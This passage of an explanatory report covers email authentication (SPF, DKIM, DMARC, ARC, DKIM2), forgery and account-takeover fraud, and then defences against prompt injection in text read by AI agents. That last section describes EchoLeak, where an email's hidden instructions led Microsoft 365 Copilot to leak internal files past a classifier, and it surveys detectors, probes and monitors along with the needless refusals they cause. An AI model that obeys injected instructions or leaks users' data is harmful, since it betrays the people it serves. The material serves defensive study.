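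Selectors let a domain have several keys at once. To replace a key, the bank publishes a new one beside it, starts signing with the new key, and removes the old one once mail signed with it has had time to arrive. The bank can also give an advertising company a separate key and later withdraw it without affecting other mail.

Code signing relies on certificate authorities to check who owns a key, but DKIM does not use them. The receiver gets the public key directly from the signer's domain (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*). This makes DKIM much easier to deploy on millions of domains, but it also means that nobody vouches for the domain's owner and that DKIM is only as secure as the DNS.

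A valid DKIM signature shows that the owner of the signing domain takes some responsibility for the message. The signing domain doesn't have to match the From line, because many organisations have others send mail for them. The forger can therefore sign the fake bank message as crook.example and pass the DKIM check. An unsigned forgery may also get through, because the receiver can't tell from DKIM whether the bank signs all its mail.

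RFC 6376, the current DKIM specification, replaced RFC 4871 in September 2011. The IETF made it a full Internet Standard in July 2013, as announced in the RFC Editor's *STD 76, RFC 6376 on DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2013).

### DMARC checks the visible address

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) requires the domain checked by SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the visible From address, which SPF and DKIM alone do not require. This match is called DMARC alignment. A message passes DMARC if it passes at least one of the two checks with a matching domain. The bank's message passes both checks with a matching domain. The forger's message passes SPF and DKIM for crook.example, but its From address uses bank.example, so it fails DMARC.

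By default, two domains match if they fall under the same organisation's domain, so mail signed by news.bank.example can carry a From address at bank.example. Domain owners can require an exact match instead, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all have found the relaxed rule sufficient. However, under the relaxed rule, someone who takes control of one subdomain may be able to send mail as the bank itself.

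The bank publishes its DMARC policy in a third DNS record:

`_dmarc.bank.example  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example"`

The bank uses the p= value to tell receivers how it would like them to treat messages that fail. With "none", the bank expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it regards the messages as suspicious, and receivers typically put them in the spam folder. With "reject", it considers them clearly unauthorised, and receivers can refuse them.

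Receiving servers send regular reports to the address in the rua= value. These summarize the mail the servers have seen with bank.example in the From line, and whether it passed. The reports reveal forgeries, but Herr and Levine think they may be even more useful for finding the domain owner's mistakes. The bank might learn that a branch uses an outside newsletter service that nobody added to the SPF record. It can publish "none" while it fixes such problems, then move to a stricter policy.

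A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. DMARC doesn't check the part of the address before the @, so it can't verify which employee sent a message. It also doesn't stop mail from look-alike domains or stolen accounts. Herr and Levine describe it as one input to a larger filtering decision. For instance, if a message from a bank's domain passes, the receiver can apply the bank's reputation to it.

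The first DMARC RFC, RFC 7489, appeared in 2015 as an "Informational" document, which is not an IETF standard (DMARCguard, 2026). Its revision, known as DMARCbis during preparation, appeared in May 2026 as three standards-track documents. RFC 9989 (Herr and Levine) contains the core protocol, RFC 9990 covers summary reports, and RFC 9991 covers reports on individual failures. RFC 9989 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the standards track.

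### What forwarding breaks

So far the bank's server has delivered the message directly. But the club may use the address treasurer@club.example for whoever is treasurer, and forward mail sent there to that person's own mailbox. This year the treasurer is Jones, who uses a different provider.

When the club forwards the bank's message, Jones's provider receives it from the club's server. If the server keeps bounces@bank.example in the MAIL FROM command, SPF fails, because the club's server is not on the bank's list. If it substitutes an address at club.example, SPF can pass, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. The bank can't fix this by listing the club's server, because it would have to list every forwarder its customers might use. The club hasn't changed the text, so the DKIM signature remains valid and the message still passes DMARC.

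RFC 9989 therefore forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone. A forwarded message can still be refused even if it has a valid DKIM signature, because some receivers reject mail as soon as it fails an SPF record ending in "-all", before the sending server has transmitted the message and its signature. The bank's DMARC reports won't show these refusals, since the receiver never received the From line.

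Now suppose the club turns the treasurer's address into a mailing list for its committee. The list software adds "[Committee]" to the subject and an unsubscribe footer to the body. Both changes alter text the bank signed, so DKIM fails. Like almost all mailing lists, this one puts its own address in the MAIL FROM command, so SPF passes only for club.example. Neither check passes for bank.example, so the committee members' providers may refuse a genuine message from the bank.

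| Message with bank.example in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly by the bank | Passes for bank.example | Passes for bank.example | Pass |
| Forged by the owner of crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Fail |
| Sent by the bank, forwarded unchanged | Fails for bank.example | Passes for bank.example | Pass |
| Sent by the bank, changed by the club's list | Passes for club.example | Fails for bank.example | Fail |

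The forgery and the genuine message from the list both fail DMARC because the domain authenticated in each case differs from the one in the From line. A receiver needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### The mailing lists that broke in 2014

This problem became widespread in 2014, when AOL and Yahoo published strict DMARC policies for their users' addresses. Spammers had stolen users' address books and were sending mail that appeared to come from people the recipients knew. The policies helped block that mail, but according to CircleID (2015) they also disrupted nearly every discussion list in the world.

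Mailing list members who didn't use Yahoo could lose their subscriptions. If a Yahoo user posted to a list, other members' providers might reject the message because it failed DMARC. After repeated rejections, the list software would treat those members' addresses as invalid and automatically unsubscribe them.

List operators responded by changing the From line. Some lists replace the author's address with the list's own. Others build the author's address into a new one, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC because the visible domain belongs to the list. But DMARC now verifies only the list, and readers have to trust its operator about who wrote the message. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal", but all mailing list software now includes one.

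To prevent further damage, RFC 9989 states that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject". An owner who wants to do so anyway should first publish "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for an equally long period, and compare the effects on real mail. Receivers must not reject a message merely because it fails DMARC and the domain's policy is "reject". If they have no other evidence, they should treat the policy as "quarantine".

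Herr and Levine don't expect this advice to have much effect. They write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect it. Mail from lists that don't change the From line is still frequently rejected.

### ARC and the problem of trusting forwarders

In 2014, people often suggested that receivers allowlist known mailing lists, since large providers already had a good idea where the lists were. The DMARC group instead proposed the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) in October 2015. The IETF published it as an experimental protocol, RFC 8617, in July 2019.

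ARC lets a forwarder record a message's authentication results before changing the message. When the bank's message reaches the club, the club's server checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC and writes the results in a new header field. It then signs the results and the message it sends on. Any later forwarder does the same, which creates a chain. Jones's provider will find that DMARC fails, but it can verify the club's record that DMARC passed earlier.

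The weakness is that the club could be lying. A forger can set up a server, write a fake bank message, and sign a record that the message passed every check on arrival. The signature would be valid because the forger's server did write that record. Jones's provider therefore has to know whether it can trust the forwarder before using the record to override a DMARC failure.

Adams and Levine (2026) argue in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that ARC failed on the open internet because using it widely would have required a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and after ten years nobody had built one successfully. Early adopters kept allowlists of forwarders they trusted, much as people had suggested in 2014. ARC was more useful inside a single organisation, where the operator controlled all the servers. It also could not record what a forwarder had changed, so a harmless footer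 and a fraudulent payment link looked alike.

Adams and Levine want the IETF to declare ARC "Historic" and discourage new uses of it, but the IETF hasn't agreed. According to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), the working group's chair proposed on 14 November to set the draft aside until DKIM's successor is finished. In late November, ARC was still officially experimental.

That successor, DKIM2, would record which servers forwarded a message and what they changed. In the 1 November 2026 version of *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana propose that each server that forwards a message add its own digital signature. A server that changes the message would also have to add a "recipe" for undoing the change. Jones's provider could then remove "[Committee]" and the footer, recover the bank's original text, and verify the bank's digital signature on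 it. If the club's list had inserted a payment link, the provider could see that the link came from the club.

DKIM2 is also meant to stop replay attacks. A spammer can open an account with a reputable provider, send one advertisement to an address they control, and receive a copy with the provider's valid DKIM signature. They can then send that copy to a million people from other servers, and it will still pass DKIM. Under DKIM2, the provider also signs the address it is delivering the message to, so a receiver can detect copies sent to other addresses.

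DKIM2 is a form of provenance tracking, because each message carries a record of who handled and changed it. A receiver still has to judge the forwarders, but it can judge them by what they changed. DKIM2 is still a draft, so it is too early to know whether enough mail servers will adopt it to solve the forwarding problem.

### Why adoption was slow

Organisations that send mail do most of the work of setting up DMARC. A large company has to find every system that sends mail in its name, including outside services for payroll, invoices and newsletters, and configure each one. If it misses one and publishes a "reject" policy, receivers may refuse genuine mail from that system. A bank that criminals often impersonate has good reason to do this work, but the owner of a little-known domain gains much less. Much of the benefit goes to receivers, who can identify senders more reliably.

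Receivers also had little power to demand authentication while many legitimate senders lacked it. If 30% of the legitimate mail reaching a provider were unauthenticated, for example, refusing unauthenticated mail would block that 30% too. So the provider would accept unauthenticated mail, and those senders would have no reason to change. A very large provider can get senders to authenticate, because few businesses would accept losing contact with all of its users.

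In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) announced stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These bulk senders had to authenticate their mail properly, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set level. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. In May 2025, Microsoft began requiring authentication from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com.

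All three companies require bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but accept a DMARC policy of "none". Senders can therefore avoid the risk of losing genuine mail through a strict policy. They can also meet the rules without asking anyone to block mail that forges their domain.

Google tightened its enforcement gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that messages that break the rules face temporary or permanent rejection starting in November 2025.

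### What the requirements changed

Many domain owners acted as soon as the rules took effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly adopted email authentication, DMARC records or both in the first 60 days of 2024. More than half a million of them were among the top ten million domains, which is over 5% of that group. Valimail sells DMARC services, and its count doesn't separate domains that enforce a policy from those that publish "none".

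The Australian Signals Directorate measures enforcement by regularly scanning government domains, so these results, unlike its allowlisting figures, don't depend on self-reporting. It counts a domain as having effective email security only if a valid DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject" covers it. The share of domains meeting this standard rose from 5% in 2018 to 65% in May 2023 and 85% in May 2025.

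The share of government bodies with at least 90% of their domains protected rose much less, from 49% in May 2023 to 52% in May 2025, because a few bodies that own many domains were responsible for much of the recent progress. Nearly half of government bodies still had no enforced policy on more than a tenth of their domains, and a forger can impersonate a body using any one of its unprotected domains.

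Kumaran, writing for Google, reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2022 requirement. For 2024, Valimail cites Google's figures of a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer messages, and a 50% increase in bulk senders following best security practices. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same fall, unauthenticated messages dropped from about 408 billion to about 143 billion.

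These are large reductions, but filters still handle far more mail. At the rate Google reports, Gmail blocks 265 billion unwanted emails about every 18 days. The fall in unauthenticated mail also doesn't measure how much less spam or fraud people received. Some of the fall comes from legitimate companies that started authenticating newsletters they already sent. Spammers also lower the count when they set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for their own domains.

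## Harmful email that passes authentication

SPF, DKIM and DMARC check who sent a message, but they don't check whether anyone should want it. When SPF was new, some people nevertheless expected that identifying senders would end spam.

### The promise to end spam by 2006

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* reports that he was counting on forms of "proof" from the sender. The sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could handle, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was easy for a few messages but would take too much computing power for millions. Gates had the highest hopes for a third method, in which a stranger would put money at risk with each email and the recipient could keep it if the message was unwanted.

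Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a national list of people who didn't want marketing emails, like the successful Do Not Call list for telephones. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against creating one yet, because spammers would use it as a directory of working addresses and investigators couldn't trace the spammers. The FTC wrote that any such registry was "doomed to fail" without authentication, but once authentication was in place, better filters and law enforcement might make a registry unnecessary.

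The FTC also saw gaps in the proposed standards, which could verify that a message came from the domain ftc.gov but not which person there had sent it. Spammers had infected large numbers of home computers and were sending mail from them. Microsoft's anti-spam manager estimated that these computers sent between 15% and 60% of all spam. An infected computer can send mail through its owner's email provider, so the message may look authentic. The FTC said it would consider studying later whether authentication and better filters together had substantially reduced spam.

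### Spammers adopt SPF

Early measurements suggested that spammers could easily pass SPF checks. CipherTrust, an email security company, examined mail sent to its customers in the summer of 2004. According to *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), 34% more spam than legitimate mail passed SPF, and a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail. Spammers had published SPF records for domains they owned, so their mail passed without any forgery.

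There was more spam than legitimate mail to begin with, so the 34% doesn't mean that a spam message was more likely to pass. Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* cites an estimate that 60% of email was spam in January 2004, or 150 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. If CipherTrust's customers received the same mix, a spam message was about 11% less likely to pass than a legitimate one (1.34 / 1.5 ≈ 0.89), so an SPF pass was almost no use to a filter in telling them apart.

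The evidence was also thin. LinuxSecurity (2004) reports that only about 5% of the roughly two million messages came from domains with a valid authentication record, so most mail could neither pass nor fail. A contributor to *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (2004), a discussion among network operators, complained that the study contained several big mistakes, such as counting records for a standard that didn't exist yet. He found SPF records among the spam in his own mailbox, but they were very uncommon. *Spam Spotlight on Reputation* (Callaghan, 2004) reports that another security company, MX Logic, found SPF records for 10% of spam. The estimates of how many spammers had adopted SPF differ, but all of them show that some had.

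### Real domains with unfamiliar owners

A fraudster who can't forge bank.example can register bank-alerts.example and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. The fraudster's messages will pass every check because the receiving server correctly identifies the domain as bank-alerts.example, but the sports club's treasurer may glance at the address and think the bank sent them. A filter can look for new domains that resemble well-known names. Authorization is more reliable if the rule names the exact domain, since a rule for bank.example doesn't cover bank-alerts.example.

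A throwaway domain doesn't need to resemble any other domain. The spammer registers it, sends as much mail as possible, and abandons it when filters begin to block it. Authentication again correctly identifies the sender, but this is useless because the domain has no history and its owner doesn't care what happens to it. The receiver has to judge the content or apply a rule about what any stranger may request.

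A large free email provider's domain, by contrast, has a long history, but millions of strangers share it. If a fraudster opens an account there and enters the supplier's name as the display name, the message passes DMARC for the provider's domain. The check identifies the provider but not the person, which is the gap the FTC had noticed. A receiver can't block the whole domain without losing a lot of legitimate mail, so it depends on the provider to find and close abusive accounts.

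### Phishing from a colleague's account

An attacker who takes over an existing account also gets its reputation and contacts. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied how often attackers send phishing emails from employees' accounts, using 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. When they found a phishing email, they treated an SPF or DKIM pass as evidence that it came from the employee's real account, and therefore that the account had been compromised.

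They found 1,902 phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts to just over 101,000 recipients. They had chosen 23 of the organisations because these had already reported such attacks, and the other 69 at random. Ten of the 69, or 14%, had at least one attack in the seven months. By a conservative estimate, 11% of the attackers took over another employee's account.

Most of the attackers made little use of the private mail they could read. Only 7% of the attacks used a targeted message, and the usual lures were a shared document or a warning about the recipient's account. But one attacker replied to people who asked whether the email was genuine, then deleted the phishing email from the account owner's mailbox. Recipients who reply to check an email therefore can't rely on the answer, because it may come from the attacker.

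Ho and colleagues also built a detector for these attacks. They trained a model on known attacks, using the number of people who received an email, how much that group differed from the groups employees had written to in the past month, whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing, and how obscure the linked websites were. The obscurity of the linked websites accounted for 42% of the model's weight and the number of recipients for 34%, while the suspicious phrases accounted for only 6%.

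On later mail, the detector caught 96 of 110 known attacks (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but attacks were so rare that about three in four of its alarms were false.

The 87.3% figure can't be applied to payment fraud. A thief who writes to one accountant and includes no link would avoid most of what the detector looks for. Ho and colleagues also point out that the attacks they knew about mostly reached many people or were easy to recognise. Only 40 of the emails that users reported contained a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment.

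A stolen account hides who wrote a message better than a look-alike domain does, because even a careful reader will misidentify the sender. The content may look normal too. The remaining check is authorization, as in the earlier case of the supplier's stolen mailbox.

### The cost of business email compromise

This kind of payment fraud, business email compromise, led to 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only investment fraud cost more. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $123,000, compared with about $1,100 for complaints the FBI classed as phishing or spoofing.

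These totals cover only reported fraud and don't separate stolen accounts from look-alike domains and forged addresses, so they can't show how much of the fraud passed authentication. They also show no sign that the rules Google and Yahoo introduced for bulk senders in 2024 reduced it. Those rules were unlikely to have much effect, since a thief who writes to one accountant sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, the threshold for bulk senders.

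Banks can also catch such a fraud by the receiving account's reputation, as one of the FBI's cases shows. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to a bank account after receiving a fraudulent email in the name of a title company, and the FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. Its owner was also a victim, whom a scammer had told to send money on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the FBI's earlier request, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank, which found that the payment instructions were fraudulent and recalled the money.

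### Forgeries with valid digital signatures

Attackers can sometimes get another organisation's systems to authenticate a message for them. *EchoSpoofing*, by the security company Guardio, describes a 2024 campaign in which forged emails from disney.com carried valid DKIM signatures. Guardio found no mistake in Disney's DNS record that would explain this, and nobody had stolen Disney's private key.

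The weakness was in a relay, a server that passes on mail for others. Disney sent its outgoing mail through relays run by Proofpoint, an email security company, and the relays authenticated it. Proofpoint's customers could set these relays to accept mail from Microsoft 365, which many of them used for email. But the setting didn't specify which Microsoft 365 customers to accept, according to a Proofpoint statement quoted in Channel Insider's *EchoSpoofing*. The attackers could therefore send forged mail through Microsoft 365 to Disney's relay, which passed it on as Disney's.

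The attackers also impersonated Nike and IBM, according to Dark Reading's *Disney, Nike, IBM Signatures Anchor 3M Fake Emails a Day*. Halon, which sells email software, says the campaign peaked at 14 million messages in one day in early June. ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions* describes how Proofpoint then gave its customers a simpler way to specify whose mail their relays should accept.

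Receivers misidentified who produced these messages because authorization had already failed at the relay. The relay could send mail as Disney and did so for strangers, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has warned of a similar weakness at companies that host email for many customers. Some of these companies check which customer has logged in but not which domains that customer may use, so one customer can send authenticated mail in another's name.

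Replay attacks, which DKIM2 is meant to stop, don't require a faulty relay. *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* (Apostol, April 2025) describes a case in which attackers got Google to send them a genuine security alert containing wording they had chosen, then re-sent it to their victims. Abnormal AI explains that the message still passed authentication even though it came from a server unconnected with Google. Google first declined to act but later agreed to fix the flaw that let attackers insert their own wording.

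Google wrote and signed the alert, but the attackers supplied its most important words and chose who would receive it. DKIM verifies only Google's role in producing the message.

### When mail programs disagree about the sender

A forged email can pass authentication even when the domain's owner and the receiver have both configured everything correctly. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) assumed that the impersonated domain had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC properly and that the receiver rejected everything that failed DMARC. They searched the standards for places where two pieces of software might interpret the same message differently, then used these to create test messages for 10 email providers and 19 email clients. They found 18 types of attack, and every provider and client was vulnerable to some of them.

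Some of the attacks exploited inconsistencies between parts of a single mail server. The part that checks SPF might verify one address while the part that checks DMARC compares a different one with the From line. Six of the ten providers were vulnerable to these attacks. In other attacks, the server verified one address and the mail program displayed another. Attackers could also add material to a message that a real company had signed, so that the reader saw something else but the digital signature remained valid. All ten providers were vulnerable to both of these last two types of attack.

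*Forward Pass* (2023) traces such problems to the way engineers added SPF, DKIM and DMARC to existing email one at a time. Each standard deals with a slightly different threat in a slightly different way, so the combination is hard to reason about even if each part works as intended.

Gmail immediately fixed the flaws behind two of the reported attacks. Microsoft disregarded the report because the attacks relied on deceiving people, which it didn't count as a security vulnerability. The Russian provider Mail.ru considered blocking messages with ambiguous addresses but found that too many genuine messages had unusual headers. It faced the same choice between false positives and false negatives as a spam filter, even though sender authentication was supposed to avoid guesswork about odd-looking messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the server should pass the verified address directly to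 the mail program, so that the program doesn't have to work out the sender again.

### How filters use a verified name

Passing authentication doesn't show that a message is safe, but it gives a filter a name it can use to look up the sender's past behaviour. In an invented example, a message comes from an unknown sender, so the filter has no past behaviour to look up. The message's wording is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If half of the mail from unknown senders is spam, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 50/51, or 98%, that the message is spam.

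Suppose the message comes from bank.example, and only one in 10,000 of the bank's past messages was harmful. Before the filter checks the wording, the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999. The wording multiplies those odds by 50, which gives a probability of about 0.5%. The filter can therefore deliver the bank's warning about an overdue payment, although it would block the same words from a stranger.

This works only if forgers can't use the bank's name. If they sent as many messages from bank.example as the bank did, half of the mail under that name would be harmful. The probability would return to 98%, and the filter would block the bank's own message too. Authentication lets the filter apply the bank's good record to the bank's mail without also applying it to forged mail.

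Before providers could verify domains, they often had to attach reputation to a server's internet address. The FTC describes blocklists of addresses that had relayed spam and allowlists of marketers who had agreed to a provider's rules. The provider didn't filter mail from marketers on its allowlist, but removed a marketer after a certain number of complaints. Providers used allowlists in response to serious false positives. One company estimated that providers were blocking or filtering 17% of the marketing email that people had agreed to receive.

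A verified domain is a better basis for reputation than a server's address. A company keeps its domain when it changes servers, and it doesn't get blamed for email that other companies send from the same server. Callaghan reported in September 2004 that businesses would have to rely more on reputation because spammers were publishing SPF records.

Filters also use the result of each check as one piece of evidence among many. CipherTrust's product treated SPF as one of more than a thousand characteristics of a message. SpamAssassin, a free filter, uses an algorithm to set a score for each characteristic. Skoll (2004), who wrote another filtering program, joked in *OT but interesting hopefully* that the answer to CipherTrust's findings was to penalise mail that passed SPF. If the findings were true, he added, SpamAssassin's algorithm would adjust the scores by itself. Microsoft likewise combines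 SPF, DKIM and DMARC with its own methods of detecting forged senders.

Reputation is least helpful when a sender is new or has just changed. A filter has to treat every domain without a record as suspect, because spammers could otherwise escape a bad reputation by registering another domain. This hurts honest newcomers, as Symantec's warnings about rare files hurt small software companies. When a thief takes over a trusted account, the filter should be stricter, but the account's good record makes it more lenient. The 0.5% in the example is based on the bank's past, which doesn't predict what a thief will send. Filters therefore still need to inspect mail from trusted senders, especially for changes such as an unusual group of recipients or a link to an obscure website.

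### Did authentication fail?

Spam was still a serious problem when Gates's deadline arrived. *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) said it had become much worse. Spammers were sending it from networks of hijacked computers, which made identity checks "almost irrelevant", and were using random text and images to get past Bayesian filters. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* cites a later Microsoft report that spam made up 97% of all email.

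But people read much less spam than spammers sent. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* points out that spam still used enormous amounts of bandwidth and storage, but modern filters had greatly reduced its effect on users. Most of that improvement came from filters, since few domains authenticated their mail. Gates had based his prediction on payments as well as authentication, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, so its failure doesn't show how well authentication works on its own.

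Defenders of SPF replied that it was never meant to stop spam. Dmitri Alperovitch, a research engineer at CipherTrust, told TechNewsWorld that its purpose was to authenticate the sender, and "that's exactly what it's doing." DeJean (2004), a university systems engineer, also wrote in *OT but interesting hopefully* that SPF wouldn't stop spam but would help prevent forgery.

They were right about what SPF does, but supporters of authentication had sometimes promised more. The FTC wrote that effective authentication, together with better filtering, "would greatly reduce the volume of spam". That forecast is still hard to test, because the largest providers had spent two decades improving their filters by the time they required authentication, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

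Authentication has worked better against forgery. Where a bank enforces DMARC and the receiver respects its policy, a stranger who puts the bank's address in the From line can no longer expect the message to arrive. Attackers can still exploit a badly configured relay or a difference in how two programs interpret a message, but companies can fix these faults, and Proofpoint and Gmail have fixed some. No improvement to SPF, DKIM or DMARC would stop mail from a look-alike domain or a stolen account, because the checks already identify the domain correctly.

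## Detecting injected instructions in what an AI agent reads

An AI agent that reads a company's mail will see messages from look-alike domains and stolen accounts, which pass sender checks and may contain prompt injections. The easiest defence to add is a detector, a program that examines each email, web page or tool result (the text a tool returns) before the agent reads it and blocks whatever looks like an injected instruction. A developer can add one without changing the agent, just as a company can put a spam filter in front of its existing mail server.

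### How the detectors work

Trained text classifiers work much like spam filters. Prompt Guard, from Meta, and PIGuard, from academic researchers, are small language models trained on examples of harmless and injected text. Each gives a piece of text a score, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The score also depends on how the words fit together, whereas Graham's spam filter treated words as independent.

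*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead asks a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. If it does, the model copies out the injected part and ordinary software deletes the matching words. The agent can then use the remaining text to complete the user's task.

PromptArmor was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless tool results and missed 0.13% of injected ones, and the attack success rate fell from about 55% to zero. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model that often followed injected instructions could nearly always recognise them when asked. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the guard, PromptArmor wrongly flagged 11% of harmless results and missed 16% of injected ones.

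A third detector, DataSentinel, relies on a known-answer test. It gives a separate model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). If the model repeats the key, DataSentinel accepts the text. Otherwise, the text has probably taken control of the model. DataSentinel's developers made this test model easy to hijack so that even a weak injection would show up. The method resembles the emulators in antivirus products, which let a suspicious program run where it can do no damage. It also has a similar weakness, because a text may have no effect on the test model and still affect the agent.

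Probes examine a model's internal activity while it reads. Language models use attention, a set of weights that control how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. A model has many "attention heads", each with its own weights. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measure how each head divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

ratio = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

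Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.6 to the instructions, 0.2 to an email and 0.2 to formatting markers. Ignoring the markers, the instructions' share of the weight is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If an injection in the email shifts the weights to 0.3 for the instructions and 0.5 for the email, that ratio falls to 0.375. The ratio from one head is weak evidence, so a probe combines the ratios from many heads using a simple formula fitted to labelled examples.

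BASIS has two such probes. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other whether the model is about to follow it. BASIS blocks the text only if both scores are high. Current models ignore many injections, so a detector that blocks every text containing one will stop work that the model could have finished safely. In tests on six open models, the second probe substantially reduced these needless refusals.

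Probes need access to the model's internals, so companies that use somebody else's hosted model can't use them, as Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. These companies can still monitor what the agent does after it reads the text, as behaviour blocking monitors what programs do. AlignmentCheck, another Meta tool, reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has hijacked it. In more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, it ranked a compromised run as more suspicious than a normal one about 91% of the time. Copty and colleagues reached 95% with a monitor that also had a description of the agent's intended purpose.

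### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal files and could then pass information from those files to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

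Microsoft had a classifier to catch such emails, but this one read like a note to the employee, and the classifier let it through. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) mentions other attacks on commercial systems in which a calendar invitation or shared document got past a purpose-built classifier.

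Sender authentication wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, since the attacker could send the email from their own domain. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's access to the files on the attacker's behalf.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

Developers usually choose a detector by its score on a public test. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, checked whether those scores predict how detectors behave inside an agent. To get tool results that were certain to be harmless, Liu skipped the language model and ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (simulated customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu then planted known injections in the same kinds of results and tested 15 detectors. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older test of emails, tables and code.

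The table lists three of the detectors. The last three columns show how many injections each detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% false positives on that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
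| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had used BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects such injections effectively, so a company relying on that comparison could have picked one of the worst detectors for its agent.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples, but none of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool results. Training on those 53 didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the tool results containing them and 55.8% of those containing the others. Horizon-Labs had trained on none of these attacks, as far as Liu could find, but its training data contained injections planted in documents and tool results. The form of the training text seems to affect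 what a detector learns more than the particular attacks in it do.

Document length also affects detection. A separate study, *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), tested detectors on research papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that ran to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Prompt Guard 2, which had raised almost no false alarms on short tool results, flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, depending on their type. DataSentinel flagged between 54% and 100%. A classifier from the company Protect AI flagged no harmless documents but missed every injection. PIShield, which uses a model's internal signals, also had no false alarms, but it missed 13% of the injections in code changes and 85% of those in email threads.

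Splitting each document into pieces didn't solve the problem. Detectors missed more injections in long pieces, and short pieces led to more false alarms. For example, if each piece of a harmless document had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a document of 50 pieces would set off at least one about 39% of the time.

### False alarms

Some harmless text contains the words that attackers use. A detector that has learned to associate "ignore" and "previous" with attacks may block a colleague's message that says, "Please ignore my previous message, the meeting is at three." The PIGuard paper introduces NotInject, a set of such harmless prompts for measuring this over-blocking, and PIGuard, a detector trained to avoid it.

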